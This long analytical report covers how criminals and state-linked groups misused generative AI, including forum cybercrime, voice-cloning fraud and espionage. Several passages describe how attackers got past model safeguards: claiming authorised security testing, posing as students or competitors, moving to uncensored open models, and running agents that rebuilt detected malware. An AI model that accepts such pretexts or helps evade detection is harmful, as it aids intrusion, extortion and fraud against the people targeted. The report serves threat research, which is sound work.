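The Cambridge team begins its explanation with the 1980s and early 1990s, when a small number of skilled people wrote their own cybercrime tools. Since then a service industry has grown up in which specialists rent out hacked computers, sell access to company networks or run attacks for a fee. Beginners can buy what they need or copy an old script, so they mostly don't need software that helps them write code. The harder work is the dull work of keeping servers running, dealing with customers and laundering stolen money.

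Hughes and colleagues borrow a six-part model from earlier work by Ross Anderson and others, who treated criminals as entrepreneurs. In this model, the conditions for a new kind of crime must exist, and people must overcome barriers to entry such as lack of skill. They then compete to find a way to scale up, run into bottlenecks, and need defenders to be absent or ineffective. Growth stops at saturation, when too many criminals are chasing the same victims or resources.

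AI-written blogs were easy to produce in large numbers because website templates and advertising networks already existed, and almost anyone could ask a chatbot for an article. But search engines pushed poor sites down their rankings, and more articles competed for fewer readers, so the number of blogs could grow enormously without making their owners rich. Romance scammers reported a similar problem, as potential victims had become warier of automated messages or were talking to chatbots instead. Some sellers decided that a real woman who answered her own messages was now worth more.

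Criminal start-ups also have a harder time than legal ones. They have no outside investors, reliable information spreads slowly, and rivals may steal from them. The police arrest some of their skilled people and the legal technology industry hires others. Few can spend a year developing something that might not work. TrendAI reached much the same view from its own observations, arguing that criminals want an easy life and adopt a new tool only if it is more profitable than what they already use.

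This theory explains the behaviour of people who buy and sell on forums. The Cambridge team deliberately excluded organised crime groups and states. The researchers also could not see invitation-only groups or people who talk only in private. They argue that if someone had found a really useful method, tools or tutorials for it would have reached the forums. That is reasonable for anything a person could profitably sell, but someone making a lot of money from a method that works only while few people know it has good reason to keep it secret.

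### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 threads. The original sample had grown by about 2,600 threads a month. If the researchers collected the later threads in the same way, the rate over the last seven months was about 11,000 a month. Part of the rise could come from forums or older threads newly added to the archive, but interest probably grew a good deal.

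The main change was that vibe coding, in which people describe a program in plain language and let AI write it, became normal on the forums from January 2026. Many members used Claude, as programmers at legal companies did. They mostly wanted ordinary software for running an illegal business, not tools for breaking into computers. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it.

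Forum members often announced that they had finished a software project with AI, then complained that it earned nothing. Prices for programming work fell, and some people who lived off fraud were also taking low-paid manual jobs. Fraudsters sold forum members access to Claude that did not exist. Members also talked more about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, but largely about using them to run bots and do administrative chores.

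### Abuse reports before and after ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* seems to show a much faster and larger effect. Its authors, Luu and Samuel (2025), compared reports of online abuse before and after ChatGPT's release. One set of data came from AbuseIPDB, where people and security systems report internet addresses involved in spam or attacks. The other came from Chainabuse, a site for reporting cryptocurrency scams. Both sets end in October 2023. For the number of reports *Y* in week *t*, they fitted the equation

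Y = a + bt + cX + ds + e

where *X* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, *s* is the number of weeks since the release, and *e* is random variation. The number *b* gives the existing trend, *c* any sudden jump at the release, and *d* any change in the trend afterwards.

The number of addresses reported each week jumped by an estimated 1.12 million, roughly a quarter above what the earlier trend predicted. Weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by about 722, or roughly three-quarters. Both jumps remained statistically significant in a second type of model, which for the scams also accounted for the price of Bitcoin.

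ChatGPT is an unlikely cause, because a sudden jump on that date would require huge numbers of criminals to have started using it almost immediately, in the same weeks that Check Point Research was finding beginners' scripts. Luu and Samuel picked the date in advance, and their method would also show a jump there if reports had risen somewhat earlier or later for another reason. One possible reason is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. It left many frightened customers for swindlers to target, and the Bitcoin price would not fully capture that effect. Reports can also rise because more people or systems are reporting.

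Luu and Samuel found that reported abuse was higher in 2023 than the earlier trend predicted, but their results do not show who was responsible or whether those people used AI. They warn that their method cannot establish cause with certainty. Because the study had no comparison group that ChatGPT could not have affected, its results do little to contradict the forum study.

### Criminals who do not post

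Individual cases are stronger evidence against the Cambridge team's calm conclusion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic had released an early version of Claude Code that February, so the lag between release and misuse was six months at most.

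A single demand of that size was many times WormGPT's known income. The case shows that by 2025 one person could commit serious extortion using AI for much of the work, but not how many others were doing so. Hughes and colleagues are wary of such reports because AI and security companies can gain from making a few experiments look like a trend. But their forum data could not have ruled this case out, since someone extorting hospitals has little reason to discuss it on an open forum, and 17 victims would not show up in a count of threads.

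The logs that Cisco Talos published in 2026 help to fill this gap. AI programming tools often save a user's requests on the machine where they run, and Cisco Talos collected these files from criminals who had failed to protect them. Cisco Talos gives no total, so the cases show what some criminals managed to do but not how common it was. More careful criminals are also presumably missing from the logs.

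A man who knew little about programming got a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions. The model stopped helping when his requests looked suspicious, but the basic tool already existed. A French-speaking operator with moderate skills used AI to turn published research on a security flaw into a system for collecting passwords and access keys. He had a list of 9,180 target computers and data from 54 victims. More skilled operators built a set of agents that could break into a network and stay there without human help, and they succeeded several times, mainly in Southeast Asia.

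Cisco Talos and the Cambridge team agree that AI helps skilled people far more than beginners. The man with the televisions got further than the forum evidence suggests he would, but he struggled to get his tool working and could not fix it without the model. The two teams mostly studied different people, and together they describe a large group that gained little and a much smaller one, of unknown size, that gained a lot.

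Cisco Talos and Hughes and colleagues disagree about safeguards. According to Cisco Talos, most of the criminals in its logs got models to comply by claiming to have permission. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024 forum members struggled to find jailbreaks that lasted more than a week, and concluded that safeguards were slowing people down. Each source's evidence is biased towards its own conclusion, because people post on forums when they are stuck, and someone who gives up after one refusal leaves no large project for Cisco Talos to find. Safeguards probably discourage many casual users but do much less to stop a person who keeps trying. Cisco Talos's general verdict is also harsher than some of its own cases suggest, since models in those cases refused to attack a live website or build a form for stealing passwords.

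### The LLaMA leak

Safeguards of this kind depend on the provider being able to enforce them, so the leak of Meta's LLaMA language models in early 2023 caused concern. Meta offered the models on 24 February to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that the model could be used for spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

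Hobbyists and researchers were the first to use the leaked model. Within weeks, programmers had it running on laptops, and a group at Stanford University had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. Other enthusiasts made versions for role-play. One of these, Pygmalion-13B, was among the five models that Lin and colleagues found behind the free malicious chatbots of 2023, so the leak did make some contribution to them.

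The sellers of criminal chatbots hardly used the leaked LLaMA model. Lin and colleagues found clues to the underlying model for seven of the 14 paid services, and six pointed to OpenAI. The seventh, FreedomGPT, linked to an uncensored version of Llama 2, which Meta had released openly in July 2023, so its makers had not needed the leak. WormGPT's base model, GPT-J, was older than LLaMA. Renting a better model from OpenAI and adding a jailbreak was evidently easier than running a weaker one themselves.

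The feared wave of crime did not appear on the forums in 2023. That absence is weaker evidence about people who worked privately, because no provider could see what they did with a downloaded model. Forum members turned to offline models mainly after late 2024, when jailbreaks for hosted models became harder to find. They complained that the offline models were slow, needed expensive hardware and gave worse results.

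Some criminals later used uncensored models as a second choice. Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking operator looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When a mainstream model refused to help, he switched to an uncensored one, probably an altered open-weight model, which did the work. In at least one case, his AI agent copied an app's entire database, including details of more than 1,300 users.

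## Voice cloning: fraudsters, trolls and a political consultant, 2019 to 2026

Fraudsters may have been the first to misuse voice cloning, whereas face-swapping began with a hobbyist and the misuse of Stable Diffusion began with an online community. In March 2019, the managing director of a British energy company took a call from a man who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller, whose voice may have been computer-generated, told him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour, and he did.

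### The false Johannes

The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, made the fraud public without naming its client. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the first report of the fraud, describes three calls. After the first payment went through, the caller rang again to say the parent company had reimbursed it. Later that day he rang a third time to ask for a second payment. No refund had arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, so the director did not pay. According to the Daily Herald's *An AI first*, the director phoned his boss, and the impostor rang while the two were still talking. Staff at the insurer called the impostor "the false Johannes". The money went from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere, and the police investigation ended without a suspect.

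Two observations support the claim that software produced the voice. The director recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, which shows that the imitation was good. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer Euler Hermes, tried a commercial cloning product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real, which shows that software could have produced the imitation. But a talented mimic could also have made the calls. Nobody recorded them, and the insurer did not know which product the thieves had supposedly used.

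Some researchers were cautious from the start about whether these frauds used synthetic audio. Croft (2019), in *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket*, quoted Ajder and colleagues as saying that nobody had provided concrete evidence of it in any of the voice frauds reported by then. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, wrote that the criminals had "apparently" cloned the voice. He also pointed out that skilled impersonators can deceive victims without AI and cover their mistakes by hurrying them.

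The live conversation is another reason for doubt. Bateman thought in 2020 that a caller could control a cloned voice by typing. But Recorded Future's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), a study of criminal forums, states that cloning still did not work in real time four years after the fraud, so a criminal had to prepare recorded answers. The false Johannes kept up a conversation with a man who knew the real one. This would have been possible with prepared answers and a bad line, but easier for a human mimic.

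Later accounts tend to leave out the doubts and sometimes get the facts wrong. The security firm Nisos calls the case the most famous criminal use of synthetic audio, but wrongly dates it to September and describes the imitated executive as British. Nisos was writing about a later attempt that used voicemail, which at least leaves a recording to examine.

Other cases make it more likely that some criminals were cloning voices by 2020. The security company Symantec said in 2019 that it knew of at least three frauds in which someone had mimicked an executive's voice, one of which cost millions of dollars. Bateman wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that his contacts in finance did not consider the energy company's case isolated. ZeroFox's *3 Notable Synthetic Media Attacks* describes a bank manager who transferred $35 million in early 2020 after a call in a company director's cloned voice.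 Symantec named no victims and Bateman named no contacts, so outsiders can't check either account. The 2019 fraud may therefore have been the first misuse of voice cloning, but this hasn't been established.

The lag can't be calculated either, because nobody knows which model the thieves used, if they used one. One product on the market, Lyrebird, from a Montreal startup, could copy a voice from a minute of speech. *Lyrebird AI Learns to Copy Voices in 1 Minute* (Crowe, 2017) reproduces the company's ethics statement, which warned of fraud, stolen identities and misled diplomats, so at least one developer had predicted this kind of crime two years earlier. Lyrebird's remedy was to release the technology to everyone so that people would learn not to trust recordings. The managing director who received the thieves' request found it "rather strange" but paid because he trusted the voice.

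### ElevenLabs' first week

The evidence is much better for ElevenLabs, a startup founded in 2022 by a former Google engineer and a former strategist at the data company Palantir. On 23 January 2023 it announced a beta version of its speech platform, intended mainly for authors and publishers who wanted their work read aloud (ElevenLabs, 2023). The platform also let users clone a voice.

The platform turns a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, which describes what is distinctive about that voice. It then generates new speech from the list and whatever text the user types. With *s* for the sample, *t* for the text, E for the part that makes the embedding and G for the part that generates speech, the process is

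speech = G(*t*, E(*s*)).

E and G stay the same for every speaker, so the user does not have to train anything. In 2017, face-swapping required hundreds of pictures and hours of computing for each new face, and Adobe's experimental voice program VoCo needed at least 20 minutes of speech. ElevenLabs advertised cloning from five seconds, though its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said in Voicebot's *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023) that a few seconds would do but a full minute was ideal.

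On Sunday 29 January, 4chan users posted clips in which a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Joseph Cox reported the clips for Motherboard the next day. One post with a wide selection of the clips linked to ElevenLabs. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that many posts mentioned the company and that some users said the company had banned them. ElevenLabs (2023) acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" on Twitter that Monday, but did not describe any. The evidence linking these clips to ElevenLabs is much stronger than the evidence that the 2019 fraud used a voice model.

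The lag was six days from the announcement. It may have been only a day or so from general access, which The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) suggests opened that weekend. Some YouTube creators, publishers and developers had been using the platform before the announcement, but there is no dated record of any of them misusing it.

Before the launch, around the New Year, ElevenLabs' post *This Voice Doesn't Exist* promised safeguards against misuse, including a watermark still in development. It said the company worked only with clients who accepted its terms, which prohibited illegal or harmful use. The post did not say who was likely to misuse the product, and its section on ethics began with the worry that professional voice actors would lose work. Like Stability AI's licence, the terms did little to restrain anonymous 4chan users.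 ElevenLabs' publicity had included a video of Leonardo DiCaprio speaking in other celebrities' voices, so the trolls were using the product much as the company had demonstrated it, although their scripts were nastier.

### Why the trolls came first

Cloning a celebrity's voice on ElevenLabs was free and took almost no skill, and anyone could find the necessary recording online. Fraudsters could use the same free accounts, but they also needed a victim, a story and somewhere to send the money, while trolls needed only an audience, which they found on 4chan. The trolls mostly picked famous people, YouTubers and cartoon or video game characters, partly because samples were plentiful and partly, no doubt, because a clip is funny or shocking only if listeners recognise the voice.

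ElevenLabs blamed "free anonymous accounts", according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, and by 1 February it had announced that it would limit voice cloning to paying customers. It had also considered checking identity documents or making users read out a set text to prove the voice was theirs. It admitted that a paywall would not always prevent abuse, but expected people to hesitate once they were less anonymous.

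The change seems to have deterred the trolls. Recorded Future found that popular clips shifted from offensive to comic afterwards, and that users on 4chan and Reddit accused the company of "killing their fun". Cloning services rarely cost more than $5 a month, so losing anonymity probably mattered more to the trolls than the price.

Criminals tried to get round the rule. Recorded Future saw more offers of paid ElevenLabs accounts on criminal forums, and sellers on Telegram who cloned voices to order. Buyers complained that the quality was too low for prices of $1,000 or more, and forums banned several of these sellers, much as users had turned against the makers of criminal chatbots. People who spoke poor English doubted that cloning would help them. Criminals were also less willing to share samples of cloned voices than other AI fakes, perhaps because ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip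 to an account. Forums may therefore be a worse guide to voice fraud than to malware. The earliest forum mention of voice cloning as a new criminal method that Recorded Future found dates from 24 August 2019, five months after the fraudster posing as Johannes called.

One company's paywall did not restrict access to other companies' tools. Lajka (2023), in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, reports that journalists at the Associated Press (AP) used a free online model to imitate two film actors' voices within minutes. She also describes a doctored video, made in the weeks after ElevenLabs' launch, in which President Joe Biden seems to attack transgender people. It had hundreds of thousands of views, though most Twitter users realised that Biden was unlikely to have said this.

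### Calls from relatives

In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, or to be holding one captive, and demands money. It is very hard to tell when scammers first used cloned voices for this, because the scam is older than voice cloning and a frightened parent on a poor line may mistake a stranger's voice for their child's. By July 2020 some victims believed that criminals had copied a family member's voice with AI, but Bateman described these reports as unverified.

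Bateman expected such calls to remain less common than indiscriminate scams, because the caller has to find out who is related to whom and obtain a recording. As cloning came to need shorter samples, recordings became easier to get, but the caller still had to research the family. In March 2023, two months after ElevenLabs' launch, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that fraudsters could use cloned voices for impostor scams and extortion. That May, Recorded Future judged that cloning worked best for single prepared recordings, including ones for extortion. This limit matters less in an emergency call than in a business call, because the supposed relative need not say much. Criminals were therefore probably using cloned voices on families by 2023, but this evidence does not show who did so first.

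### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, a recorded call in a clone of Joe Biden's voice told voters there to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, was behind the call. Within six months of the first deepfakes scandal, experts had warned that foreign intelligence agencies would use this sort of fake, and Russia-linked campaigns did later use cloned celebrity voices.

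The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, gives a detailed timeline of the operation. Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the morning of Saturday 20 January and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. By 7:12 on Sunday evening a calling company had placed 9,581 calls. They appeared to come from a number belonging to the family of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Fortune (2024) reports that Sullivan was helping to run a campaign to get people to write in Biden's name.

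The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a street magician. He showed NBC News how he had made the audio with ElevenLabs, and Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports his estimate that the work took about 20 minutes. Pindrop, a voice-analysis company, had also traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. We can therefore be about as certain of who was involved and which tool they used as in any voice-cloning case. The call came 363 days after ElevenLabs announced its beta.

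Connecticut Public (2024) reports that Kramer was then working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, and that Phillips denied knowing about the scheme. Kramer said he had meant to warn people about the dangers of AI. His explanation appeared in the press three days after Carpenter's account. It fits poorly with his choice of a local phone number, which he told investigators he had picked so that more people would answer. The FCC concluded that he intended to defraud and cause harm, and fined him $6 million.

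Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, agreed to a separate $1 million fine. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). According to the League of Women Voters, a civil case ended with a court order against him after Lingo and two other companies had settled. The acquittal does not change how the call should be classified here, because Kramer deliberately used a cloned voice in a way that risked keeping people from voting.

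Neither man fits the usual types well. Kramer was a professional, but he paid for the recording instead of selling it, and Carpenter was closer to a hobbyist for hire. ElevenLabs' payment rule had been in force for almost a year, but it did not deter Carpenter, who was willing to demonstrate his method to a television network. ElevenLabs also could not easily see the scale of the operation, because its system generated only a short recording, which a different company sent to thousands of people. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* prohibits mimicking candidates and elected officials, and using the company's tools for voter suppression.

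### A school in Baltimore County

The same month, a recording spread online in which a high school principal in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats, and the school district put him on leave. In April 2024 police charged the school's athletic director with faking the recording. They said he was retaliating against the principal for investigating his work and his handling of school money. A year later the athletic director accepted a plea deal without admitting guilt and received a four-month jail sentence.

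This case resembles those of the men who made fake pornography of former girlfriends and classmates. The target was unknown outside his community, and the recording was damaging because the people who heard it knew him. Lyrebird had worried about diplomats, and the most publicised ElevenLabs clips were of film stars, but by 2024 a private quarrel was enough reason to fake someone's voice.

### Withheld, hosted and open models

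Other developers kept their voice models from the public. Meta announced a speech model called Voicebox in June 2023 but published neither the model nor its code, citing the risk of misuse in general terms. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, but let only a small group of partners use it. The company stressed that it was an election year and urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

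OpenAI was therefore thinking of political impersonators and fraudsters, and there was already evidence for both concerns. The fake Biden call had happened two months earlier. In February 2023, Cox had got into his own bank account with a voice he cloned on ElevenLabs, in a harmless demonstration. Withholding Voicebox and Voice Engine kept the public from misusing those two models, but it probably did little to reduce voice fraud, since ElevenLabs was cheap and the AP had found a free alternative before Meta announced Voicebox.

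In August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download. Its documentation prohibited impersonating people without their consent and passing off generated speech as genuine. On 5 September, within about two weeks of the release, Microsoft disabled the page that held the code, saying that people had used the tool in ways that did not match its stated purpose. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. Microsoft did not say who had misused it or how, so the first misuser cannot be identified.

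ElevenLabs' hosted service fell between these two approaches. The company changed its rules within days but published no details about the first people to misuse the service, so outsiders learned about them from 4chan.

All of these developers, including Lyrebird, warned about harmful uses or about misuse in general. None publicly identified a type of person to guard against, so their predictions are hard to assess. Lyrebird was right about fraud and OpenAI was right about elections, but both warnings would have applied to a lone swindler or a domestic consultant as well as a foreign spy.

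### What the fraud totals include

American fraud statistics show growing losses from impersonation. Reported losses from impostor scams rose from $667 million in 2019 to $2.95 billion in 2024, and those from schemes that trick businesses into sending payments, usually by email, rose from more than $1.7 billion to $2.77 billion. Bateman cites both 2019 figures. The 2024 figures come from the FTC for impostor scams and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for business payment schemes.

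Neither total separates cloned voices from other impersonation. The FTC's category covers people who pose, by any means, as officials, relatives, well-known businesses or technical support. The FBI's covers hacked and forged email accounts, with or without a phone call. If cloned voices accounted for 1% of the impostor losses in 2024, they cost Americans about $30 million, and at 10%, about $295 million. The published total is consistent with either figure. The total also can't be used to tell whether cloning caused any of the growth since 2019, because scammers changed their methods in many other ways.

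Asking victims whether AI was involved would help only a little, because they could report only what they believed. They might mistake a good mimic for a clone, or hear a clone and never suspect it. The managing director in 2019 had spoken to his boss many times and still could not tell that the voice was fake.

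## State actors: early experiments, later campaigns, 2023 to 2026

Many experts still rank states first among the likely misusers of new models, even though hobbyists, forum users and swindlers appear earlier in the public record for faces, images and voices. The main reason is that state misuse is easier to hide. Fraud usually comes to light because someone notices that money is missing, but when an intelligence agency has a chatbot translate a stolen document, nobody outside the agency may ever find out.

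### The case for putting states first

People who rank states first point out that Russia, China and Iran were already paying people to run fake accounts and write articles under false names before generative AI, so they had an obvious use for a machine that writes fluent English. Their intelligence services employ programmers and linguists, can buy whatever equipment a new model needs, and don't have to make a profit. They also keep their methods secret, because a target who knows about a method can guard against it. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it ranked advanced persistent threats (APTs) in 2019. If that reasoning is right, few cases are known from before 2023 mostly because outsiders could see so little.

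Propaganda is much harder to hide than a spy's use of a model for research or programming, because propaganda has to be published. Investigators had also been collecting the output of Russian and Chinese networks for years. In September 2020 Facebook removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a news site that it linked to people from Russia's best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency. Analysts spotted that the portraits of the site's supposed editors were computer-generated, using a technique that had been public since early 2019. Machine-written text is harder to recognise, but a propaganda office that relied heavily on it in 2021 would have left a lot of it online.

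States may hide their misuse of new models, so a lack of evidence doesn't rule out that they were first. But treating that lack as a sign of secret misuse makes the claim impossible to disprove, since the same reasoning would apply to an agency that had never used a chatbot. Showing that states came first requires dated evidence of their misuse.

### The earliest known cases

| Kind of use | Earliest known state-linked case | Model | Age of the model |
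|---|---|---|---|
| Fake newsreaders | Late 2022, pro-China network | Synthesia's avatars | About two years |
| Help for hackers | During 2023, Chinese group | OpenAI's chatbots | 1 to 13 months after ChatGPT |
| Still pictures | About March 2023, suspected Chinese accounts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cloned celebrity voice | Mid-2023, Russia-linked film | Unknown | Unknown |
| Propaganda articles | September 2023, Russia-linked website | GPT-3 | About three years |
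| Pictures from an open-weight model | By May 2025, Russia-linked campaign | Flux | At most ten months |
| Malware that consults a model | June 2025, Russian military intelligence | Qwen2.5-Coder | About seven months |
| Largely automated espionage | September 2025, Chinese group | Claude Code | About seven months |

*Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023), a report by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, described AI-generated newsreaders presenting bulletins for Wolf News, a channel that did not exist. Graphika found the same faces in ordinary marketing videos, because the London company Synthesia rented its stock avatars to any paying customer. Graphika tied the bulletins to Spamouflage, a pro-China network it had followed since 2019, through the accounts that posted them. None of the bulletins had more than 300 views. Later that year, in August, Meta attributed Spamouflage to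 individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to OpenAI.

Microsoft identified the early pictures and the cloned voice, which imitated Tom Cruise in a fake documentary attacking the Olympic movement. It did not name the generators, so nobody can calculate the time between release and misuse for either.

The propaganda articles appeared on DCWeekly, a site that posed as a Washington newspaper. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) traced the site's switch to GPT-3, partly through instructions to the model that were accidentally left in published articles. After the switch, the site published more, and readers in an experiment found its articles about as persuasive as before. GPT-3 was already old by then, and in 2020 professional analysts had thought it too unreliable to matter to states.

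The evidence for Flux is weaker. In 2025 the research groups Reset Tech and CheckFirst studied Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign that spread fake news reports. A detection service estimated a 99% likelihood that several inflammatory pictures of migrants came from Flux. That score is only indirect evidence of use, and even if it is right, the operators could have used Flux on a website instead of downloading it.

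The main evidence in the malware case is the program itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a data-stealing program that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used against Ukraine in June 2025. The program queried an open-weight Chinese model for the commands it needed instead of storing them in its code. Google's investigators had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Ukraine's computer emergency team had also attributed the program to APT28, though with moderate confidence. APT28 could have run the model privately, but the program sent its requests to Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys, so investigators who obtained a copy of the program could see which model it used.

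Later entries in the table seem to show states using models sooner after their release, but some of this apparent acceleration comes from better observation. OpenAI began publishing reports on malicious users only in early 2024, and other providers followed. A Chinese hacker who used a hosted model in 2021 was therefore less likely to be publicly reported than one who did so in 2025.

### From translation to break-ins

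On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-affiliated hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two were from China, and the others were from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft was already tracking the groups, and OpenAI closed the accounts associated with them. The Russian group, also known as APT28, had researched satellite communications and radar. One Chinese group had translated technical papers. The North Korean group had looked for experts on Asian defence and drafted messages that it could use to deceive them. Others had asked for help with code. OpenAI concluded that its models gave these users only "limited, incremental" help beyond existing tools, and Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models.

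In January 2025, Google reached a similar conclusion about its own model, Gemini. Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had tried it, mostly to save time on research, translation and programming. Iranian groups used it the most and Russian groups very little. Google suggested that the Russians might be using Russian products, running models on their own machines or favouring another Western provider, so their limited use of Gemini was poor evidence that they made little use of AI.

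By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group thought misuse had changed because some attackers were now building models into working malware. Most of the state cases it reported were still more ordinary. A China-linked group claimed to be in a hacking competition to get help that Gemini had first refused. A well-resourced Iranian state group posed as students with a university project, then pasted into Gemini a program containing the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the group's campaign.

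In 2026 providers reported much more automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* summarised a February report that government-backed groups used AI at every stage of an attack. Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) described an operator whose behaviour matched Midnight Blizzard's, a group linked to Russian espionage. The campaign hit more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had recognised the operator's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. The operator also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving beyond simple prompts to groups of agents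 that work on their own.

States were not always first. The first attack code that Google Threat Intelligence Group believed was developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw belonged to a criminal, who planned to use it on a large scale. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports the same narrowing gap between states and attackers with fewer resources. APT28's malware is the clearest case of a state being the first documented user of a new technique.

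### The disputed espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic published the most contested case on 13 November 2025. It said that a group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September.

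The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it was working for a security company on authorised tests. Agents then looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords, sorted the data and wrote up the results, while people approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

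Security researchers objected that they could verify little of this. Anthropic had not published the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious files, that would let other companies search their own networks for the same group. It also did not explain how it had concluded that the Chinese state was behind the attacks, and China denied involvement. Anthropic had to correct a claim about speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

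Another critic, Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted by Ars Technica, doubted the automation and asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when they so often frustrated everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new, and Anthropic itself wrote that they relied mostly on freely available tools. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused people behind such studies of frightening the public to get open models regulated out of existence.

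The objection about automation is now much weaker. Otto reports that in the following ten months, Anthropic found criminals whose agents did nearly all the work in a breach affecting more than 40 companies. Cisco Talos's logs also show break-ins by agents, and this evidence is independent because Cisco does not sell Claude. But the percentage is still hard to interpret, because some steps matter much more than others. An agent could do 90% of the steps, such as running routine scans, while a person chose the target and made every other important decision.

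The objection about attribution still stands, because outsiders cannot tell from the published account whether the attacker was a military unit, a contractor, or criminals who work in the same style. Anthropic had access to account details and whole conversations, and may have had good grounds for its confidence. But anyone using the case to date a state's first use of an AI agent has to trust Anthropic's attribution.

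### Employees, contractors and sympathisers

"State-linked" covers people with very different relationships to a government. APT28 is part of Russian military intelligence, so its members are state employees. OpenAI described the ChatGPT user who reported on the smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi as "associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user's reports described 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams in others, which sounds like a government department, but it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether the user was an officer.

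Contractors appear more often than the usual picture of an elite hacking unit suggests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one campaign to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes articles placed on Latin American news sites. Some of the articles credited a person connected to a named Chinese company. A Russian operation that OpenAI (2025) examined looked like the work of a marketing firm because its accounts also made ads for unlicensed gambling. In a fake job-applicant scheme resembling others linked to North Korea, OpenAI (2025) distinguished core operators from contractors they had recruited elsewhere.

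Sympathisers act without orders or pay because they share a government's aims, and they are the hardest group to identify. A network that praises Beijing may consist of volunteers, employees or a company hoping for a contract. In a second Chinese cluster, users asked about protests, petitions and police incidents, and one called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI concluded that the cluster probably served the Communist Party's interests but could not say who employed its members. Press accounts often fail to distinguish "aligned with" a state from "directed by" it, which is a stronger finding.

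John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, presented himself as an independent activist but was at least partly a state contractor. Researchers connected him to DCWeekly and many similar sites. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on leaked documents showing that Russian military intelligence had paid him and helped him set up his own AI system. Recorded Future later found that his network was using altered versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model.

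The number of contractors somewhat weakens the argument from secrecy. A marketing firm that sells propaganda alongside gambling advertisements is less disciplined about secrecy than a government and has more reason to publicize its successes. Contractors may be over-represented among the operators that providers catch, because they are careless.

### OpenAI's cases of 2026

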